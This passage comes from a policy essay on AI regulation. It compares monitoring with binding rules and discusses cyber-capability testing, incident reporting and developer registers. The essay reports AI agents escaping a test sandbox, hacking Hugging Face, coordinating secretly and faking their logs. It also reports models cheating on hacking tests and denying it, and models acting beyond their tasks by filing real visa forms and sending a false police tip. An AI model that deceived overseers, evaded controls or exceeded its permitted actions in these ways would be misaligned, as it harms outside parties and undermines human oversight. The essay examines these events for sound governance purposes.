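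If there is only a 50% chance that anyone acts on the reports, monitoring's expected loss in the fast world rises from 50 to 70, and imposing rules now has the lower expected loss once the fast world is more than 36% likely. Monitoring keeps the smallest maximum regret only if the chance of action is above about 89%, which is a lot to expect of a legislature.

Timing is a more serious problem for people who expect transformative AI soon. According to Patel's essay, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A yearly survey could have missed the whole rise. Sarma and colleagues say that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s, and that under the shortest timelines many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time. The reporting duties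 in New York and Illinois start in January 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers. Even a government that has done all the groundwork might need about a year to bring a rule into force, and Christiano's forecast covers only a year.

Sarma and colleagues call this an argument for urgency, not against preparation. That is right if the alternative to monitoring is waiting, but if the alternative is binding rules, it is also an argument for the rules. If monitoring always finished too late in the fast world, its loss there would be 90, the same as for waiting, and adopting rules now would be preferable whenever the probability of the fast world was above 29%.

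Monitoring may also be hard to undo. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a duty to notify the government of a large training run could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually into a requirement to get approval. Belfield welcomes this and expects the institutions to create their own pressure to close loopholes. Someone who expects slow AI progress could see the same expansion as a reason to be wary of monitoring.

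On a panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). A duty to report test results would require far less surveillance than that, though Barnett's full plan, with monitored data centers and perhaps regular interviews with researchers, comes closer. If the harm from such surveillance raised monitoring's loss in the slow world from 15 to 25, monitoring would no longer beat waiting in that world, and its largest regret would only equal that of imposing rules now.

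The size of the losses can matter as much as the factors above. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation minuscule compared with those of underregulation. Grace was also the first author of the survey that produced the 2047 date, so this view doesn't come from ignoring long timelines. If every loss in the fast world were ten times as large, regulating now would be the better choice whenever the probability of that world exceeded 11%, which is within Erdil's range. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, such reasoning can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. The reasoning does need a limit, but a factor of ten is hardly extreme if the fast world carries a real risk of killing everyone.

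| Change to the example | Largest regret, monitor first | Largest regret, rules now | Rules now win if the fast world is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 | 56% |
| Even chance that nobody acts on the reports | 40 | 22.5 | 36% |
| Monitoring finishes too late in the fast world | 60 | 25 | 29% |
| Monitoring is hard to undo (slow-world loss of 25) | 20 | 20 | 43% |
| All fast-world losses ten times as large | 200 | 25 | 11% |

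Every change in the table makes monitoring look worse, partly because the original numbers are based on the assumption that it works. Other changes would favor monitoring. For example, hasty rules might fail in the fast world too. If adopting rules now led to a loss of 45 in that world instead of 30, it would be the better choice only if the probability of the fast world were above 83%.

A government can also combine monitoring with a few narrow rules, such as a duty to protect model weights from theft. Suppose this combination loses 38 in the fast world and 20 in the slow one. Its largest regret is then 8, much lower than the largest regret of any choice in the original example, and it has the lowest expected loss when the chance of the fast world is between about 29% and 71%. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest basing security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines, while policy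 on jobs can mostly respond to effects that officials observe.

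## Measuring what AI models can do before and after release

Monitoring can help a government choose well only if officials can find out what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated companies. On December 1, 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network it had built and had done so without human help. The result is alarming, but officials would need to know a lot about the test before basing a rule on it.

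### How AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra

Testers choose a threat, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's computers, and turn it into tasks they can score. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 with progressively harder tests, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when one fails.

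The range that AISI used in April 2026, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defenses, and its builders deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted way in, so a model has to find weaknesses that the builders didn't intend.

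Testers also need access to the model, which anyone can buy after release but which depends on the developer before then. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI ran it without the safeguards that normally make it refuse or limit help with hacking. If the model had refused, the testers would have learned little about its hacking ability, which someone might later use by getting around the safeguards.

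Testers also try to draw out the model's best performance, since a low score may only mean that the model ran out of time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also let the models keep submitting new answers. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual budget to the larger one.

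| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
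| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra computing barely improved results on the medical questions but improved them a lot on the expert ones. Hacking is more like the expert questions, since all ten models AISI tested on its 71 hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also usually scored higher at large token budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget every year may increasingly understate what the newest models can do.

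A comparison with people makes a score easier to interpret. Security professionals would need about 20 hours to finish the 32 steps of The Last Ones, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished them in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16. For Zero Energy, a fair comparison would need human attackers to try the same range. Some news coverage instead compared the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI spent designing, building and securing the range, but building a network is a different job from breaking into one.

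GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI said that more time or different instructions might have helped. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also acknowledged that it had set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended.

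OpenAI had published its own assessment two weeks earlier, rating the model's hacking ability "Critical", the top level on the company's scale. AISI's results support that rating. Independent confirmation is valuable because without it a government has to trust developers' ratings. But the public learned of the confirmation only after the model was on sale, and OpenAI made the decision to release it.

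### What a score must show before a rule can rest on it

If a legislature required stronger protection against theft for any model that can break into a network like Zero Energy, the rule would cost companies money, and one of them would probably challenge the test used to identify these models. The government would have to show that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure (validity), that another tester would get about the same result (repeatability), and that models with higher scores are more dangerous.

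The setup mistake weakens Zero Energy's validity. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started with an intruder's foothold in the network. Their success is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Cheating is a more general problem. AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cheating can make a model look better at the intended task than it is, although in a hacking test an unexpected shortcut may also show skill. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and may behave differently than in ordinary use.

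Repeatability is partly a matter of chance. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of *n* successes in a row = *p*ⁿ

A model with a success rate of 78% would solve a range 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are therefore strong evidence that the true rate is above 78%, which is enough for most purposes. Three successes in 10 are much less informative, because at the usual 95% confidence level they fit any true rate from about 7% to 65%. If a rule had covered models that solve The Last Ones more than half the time, those ten attempts could not have shown whether it covered Mythos Preview.

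A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold. An attacker whose model succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 76% chance of at least one success in four attempts, unless the defenders notice the failures and respond. A successful run costs $168, so a few extra attempts are cheap.

Some government reports already show this kind of uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It compares how well models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and gives a 95% confidence interval for each result so that readers can see which differences between models might be due to chance.

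A rule would also have to specify the test conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they didn't. The same model could therefore fall above or below a legal threshold depending on whether it got this feedback. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the score changes with computing power, instead of a single number, and stating the other conditions. This makes a report less misleading but harder to turn into a legal threshold.

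The link to harm is the hardest of the three to establish. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would escape detection or do real damage. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI, a research group, describes skeptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair warning against treating test scores as forecasts of disaster, but the lack of a catastrophe isn't strong evidence of safety, because safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may have needed more time.

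Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which the model attacked real software and hardware with no planted flaws. It failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest, so a perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't mean that a model can break into anything. But it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which is closer to actual harm than anything that happens inside a simulated company.

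How good a government's evidence must be depends on what it wants to do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised AISI on the range, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside the results. The paper warned that frontier models change the risks for all organizations. Such a warning can rest on a test with a setup mistake and no human baseline, because companies lose little by improving their security too early. A ban on releasing a model would need much better evidence.

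Thresholds also go out of date. AISI had meant Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used, and the institute said the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its forecasts went out of date too. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 per year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, a factor of 5.9 per year, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the next models exceeded that trend.

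Repeated testing showed that officials had underestimated the pace of progress, which is the kind of error monitoring should catch. But once every new model solves a range, the success rate no longer distinguishes between them, and a statute that names one particular test may be obsolete before it takes effect.

### Models that only their developer uses

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release because OpenAI allowed it to. Officials know less about models that companies use only internally. For these models, the new state laws rely on large developers' summaries of their own risk assessments. California requires the summaries every quarter. New York will require them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state accepts.

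The summaries are confidential. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office that receives them must restrict access to authorized staff. It may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. A developer that fails to submit a summary risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

New York's statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. Speeding up AI research doesn't count by itself. A developer whose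 models had tripled the speed of its research might mention this when assessing the risk of losing control, but the statute doesn't require a figure.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes more specific content. Its full list includes the share of computing power that goes to running internal models, how long they work without human steering, and how they score on tests of AI research. Because some of this is commercially sensitive, the paper gives priority to four disclosures that it considers useful and relatively painless:

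- which worrying behaviors the developer watches for in its models, and how it plans to respond;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safety measures apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the process for training frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these may be the most useful for monitoring, because it is a number officials can follow over time. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, they would know that people were checking much less of the work that produces the next model, even if the developer still rated the risk as low. The paper recommends a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of the models changes significantly.

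Outsiders can't easily check such reports. The paper acknowledges this but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could embarrass them later. That is probably right about outright lies, which New York's law also forbids when they are material and concern catastrophic risk. The argument is less reassuring about vague answers or honest ones based on poor data. In May 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

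In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal framework to fill the gap in the state laws. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This disclosure has an advantage over a risk summary because officials could see AI taking over research before anyone had settled how dangerous that is. But if the disclosures were public, a company that learned a rival had moved much of its computing power to automated research might hurry to do the same, so the most sensitive figures may be better reported to the government in confidence.

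### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to this kind of information in 2026. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But they couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

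METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

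Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, and METR isn't sure how well they reflect broader real-world work. The finding still matters because even the low end means that progress hasn't slowed. But the estimate couldn't be used to trigger a rule that takes effect when research has doubled in speed, because the confidence interval extends well below and well above two.

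Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore can't check that evidence, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. This concern is reasonable, since helping rivals speed up would worsen the problem METR was studying, but the redactions also benefit Anthropic by protecting its commercial secrets.

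METR negotiated some protection against misuse of the redactions. It could state its main conclusions freely, say when they depended on hidden evidence, and describe in general terms what it had seen. It had less control over the investigation. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

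The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was less informative than the private one about how much AI was speeding up research. The published version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was narrowly accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's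 own early-warning threshold.

State officials could run into the same problem with quarterly summaries. If a summary gave only the developer's verdict, officials would see "less than two" without learning that the estimate was 1.97. The estimate, its range and the method behind it would be more useful, and a company can share them confidentially without helping its competitors. There may be a quicker way to get the hidden evidence that METR saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers that evidence without a new statute, but it would cover only one company at one point in time, and research is moving so fast that the evidence would soon be out of date.

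## Incident reports and what their thresholds miss

Officials can learn from incident reports what AI models have already done, while tests and risk summaries help them estimate what a model might do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. California had required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January, but state officials decided that the law didn't cover this one.

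### How a reporting duty works

A legislature that wants incident reports has to define an incident, choose who decides whether an event fits the definition, and set a reporting deadline. It also has to name an office to receive the reports and decide who else can see them and what should happen afterwards.

In California, New York and the EU, the developer is the first to decide whether an event must be reported. This is hard to avoid, since often nobody else knows that anything happened, but a company can keep an event from officials by reading the definition narrowly. California and New York also accept reports from the public, so a hacked company could file one itself. However, their offices only have to review the reports that developers send.

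The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a report within 15 days of an incident's discovery. The New York State Senate's text gives the developer 72 hours from when it either decides that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company can't gain time by delaying its decision. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

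The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the Act, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

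| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | decides, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline for a serious hack that counts as an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| First report | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model's role, the developer's response, advice to officials |
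| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Updates at least every four weeks; a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolution |

New York and California both exempt the reports from public records requests, though officials can share them with other parts of government. The public gets a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. New York's summary must include any changes to the law that the office recommends, so a pattern in the reports could lead fairly directly to a proposal for new rules.

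### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the test computers could reach the internet only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, which might have held the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked it to the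 test.

The public therefore learned of the break-in first from the victim and then from OpenAI. More details came in late August from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

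The investigators had agreed to cover only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the problem. A regulator would particularly want to know both, because they bear on whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

### Applying the legal definitions

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. The EU's AI Act has its own list of serious incidents, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of the list's terms are vague or undefined.

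| Source | What counts | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No injury | No |
| State laws | Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage) | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the harm was far too small | No |
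| State laws | Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| State laws | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs and escaped, but the increase in risk is debatable | Disputed |
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | None reported | No |
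| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None reported | No |
| AI Act | Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Might apply if the agents had exposed personal data | Doubtful |
| AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Depends on whether damage to a company's systems is enough | Doubtful |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | Agents broke into another company's systems | Yes |

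In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the state definition in July and found that only the part about deception might apply. A developer has to report under that part only if all three of its conditions hold.

The first is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena couldn't yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but the faked logs are strong evidence that they had.

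The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED's article therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena also think the event arguably meets this condition.

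The third, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI make its actions potentially more dangerous, and that a hack with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass harm. But the statute's list of catastrophic risks includes models that escape their developer's control. Hundreds of agents carried out an attack nobody had ordered, and some falsified their records, which is evidence about that risk. So there is a reasonable case that OpenAI had to report the hack. The state official gave the opposite answer about two weeks before METR published its findings. In September the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but doesn't settle whether it covers this one.

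The third condition is also somewhat backwards. A developer must file a report only if it knows that an incident shows greater risk, but the report is meant to help officials find that out. Even if SB 53 had applied, the report might have added little, because OpenAI's public statement already contained more than the state's form covers.

The other three parts of the definition require actual harm, so they leave out some serious events. For example, if spies stole the weights of a leading model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone got hurt.

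### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the break-in reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it. They add that the Commission has included cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

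The AI Office found what OpenAI had sent insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By October it had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

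This is much closer to what supporters of monitoring want than what happened in California. The first report was thin but still useful, because it went to an office with the power to follow it up. But the AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" security incident. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company, but it can't count on hearing about every incident some other way.

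### Visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stranger and much less harmful incident. During a test, it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that nothing had compromised its systems.

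Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for reporting such incidents. The next day NIST and two federal security agencies published guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

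The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't qualify if an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, because the agent isn't the main cause. The break-in at Hugging Face easily fits this definition, and the visa applications probably do too. Classifying them this way doesn't require anyone to prove deception or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

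The weakness of the guidance is that it is voluntary. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that some general laws might apply. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it important to investors. An incident that alarms a model's developers but costs shareholders nothing could easily fall outside that rule.

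Immediate disclosure also depends on how quickly a company notices an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. New York's 72-hour clock wouldn't have started until Anthropic detected the tip, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have reduced most of the delay. A requirement to monitor agents and keep reliable logs might have helped more.

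### Where to set the threshold

No known breakout has clearly met the state definition, so the first yearly summaries could be nearly empty even though there were many incidents in 2026. Such summaries would be worse than none if legislators took them as evidence that little had gone wrong.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are valuable partly because there are more of them. A government that studies only disasters may have one or two cases to learn from, while a few dozen near misses could show which safeguards keep failing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents, as well as harmful events. The EU code's incident rules mention near misses only as background in a report on a serious incident.

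A low threshold can produce too many reports to investigate fully. AI agents constantly do small things that nobody asked for, most of which don't matter. Suppose developers report 10,000 such events a year, and an official spends a day on each. At 220 working days a year, the office needs about 45 people, which is a lot for a state agency. If officials instead spend five minutes reading each report and ten days investigating each of the most worrying 1%, five people can do the work. These numbers are invented, but they show that the burden depends heavily on how much officials do with each report. The risk of the quicker approach is that officials will miss a serious case because the developer described it blandly.

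Arnold and Llerena would require short reports on a wide range of events and save narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. In an emergency, a developer could send a brief notice first and the details after fixing the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 to combine mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, which would catch some events that a legal definition misses.

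A low threshold could also reward companies for monitoring their agents less, because a developer that watches closely finds more incidents and looks more dangerous than a rival that doesn't. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED cautioned that the others might have had some too. It later became public that Meta and Google had also had incidents. Google spoke about its own only when a newspaper asked, nearly two months after its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Minimum standards for monitoring would reduce this problem, since a company could no longer keep its count low by leaving its agents unwatched.

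### Who should investigate

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes seven recommendations. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent back to whoever runs it. They would also have to plan how to fix what went wrong, undergo checks that they had fixed it, and share the lessons with other companies.

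Its most ambitious recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for this because, although outsiders found out a great deal, OpenAI chose whether to let them in and helped decide what they could look at. EU law doesn't require an outside investigation.

Investigations could make companies less candid. As Hoefer notes, an honest account of which safeguards failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and frankly. But if the protection is too generous, a careless company could escape the consequences by confessing. American aviation law offers a narrower solution. Courts can't admit the National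 Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of a crash as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and use other evidence to establish the facts.

Companies can also object that investigators would see trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws, and would take up engineers' time during an emergency. These are good reasons to protect what investigators learn and to let urgent repairs come first, but weaker reasons to have no investigation, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic have already given METR access.

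Deciding what is "sufficiently serious" is harder. A law that ordered investigations only after a critical safety incident, as California defines the term, might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and the company under suspicion would again be the first to decide whether an incident qualified. A public body that could open investigations on its own initiative would avoid both problems. It could have started on July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack and nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

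## Deciding which developers a regulator would cover

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, an official trying to trace it would have needed to know which companies could run such capable agents and whom to call at each one. A register of developers supplies both. An agency drafting a rule on AI agents can also use it to send the draft to every covered entity, meaning every company to which the rule would apply, and legislators can use it to see how many companies a bill would burden. A company that thinks the law doesn't apply to it can say so early, when little is at stake, instead of in court after a new rule takes effect.

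New York will have taken about a year to compile a list of the large developers covered by its RAISE Act. The act became law in December 2025, and these developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Legislators chose most of that delay, but a later rule for the same companies can take effect without it.

A register would save officials little work in identifying the leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and anyone who follows the news could name most of them. A register is more useful for the companies that officials wouldn't think of, and whether it includes them depends on the test for who must register.

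### Six ways to draw the line

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. A law that aims to spare start-ups might use revenue or staff numbers, while one that aims to prevent misuse might use the results of safety tests. The choice of measure also depends on practical matters, such as how early anyone can know the figure and whether outsiders can check it.

| Test | Example | When the figure is available | Main weakness |
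|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations (EU), 10^26 (California, New York) | Before training, as an estimate | Weak guide to danger; hard to check from outside |
| Revenue | More than $500 million in the previous year (California, New York) | After the year ends | Misses a rich company with no product |
| Research spending | More than $1 billion over three years (proposed in New York) | As the company spends it | Hard to separate from a company's other costs |
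| Users | 10,000 business users (one of the EU's extra criteria) | After release | Too late for models used in-house |
| Measured capability | A score on a hacking test | During or after training | Discourages testing |
| Official designation | The EU's power to name a model that falls below its compute line | Whenever officials have the evidence | Somebody has to notice the model first |

If outsiders can't check which developers meet the test for coverage, the regulator may end up with almost none on its list. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audits from 18. Nobody could tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite this research as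 a warning about laws that let companies judge their own coverage.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using measured capability to decide which developers to cover, though it looks like the most direct test of the danger a regulator is worried about. They argue that if a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, a company could avoid it by not looking for them. They add that a law meant to find out what is dangerous shouldn't require that knowledge before it can apply to anyone.

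Besides the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute, the European Commission can consider a model's number of parameters, amount of data, energy use, test results and how many businesses use it. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model below the threshold. New York's law has no equivalent, so it won't cover a cheap model with alarming abilities until the legislature changes the definition.

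### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its training compute with a formula from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

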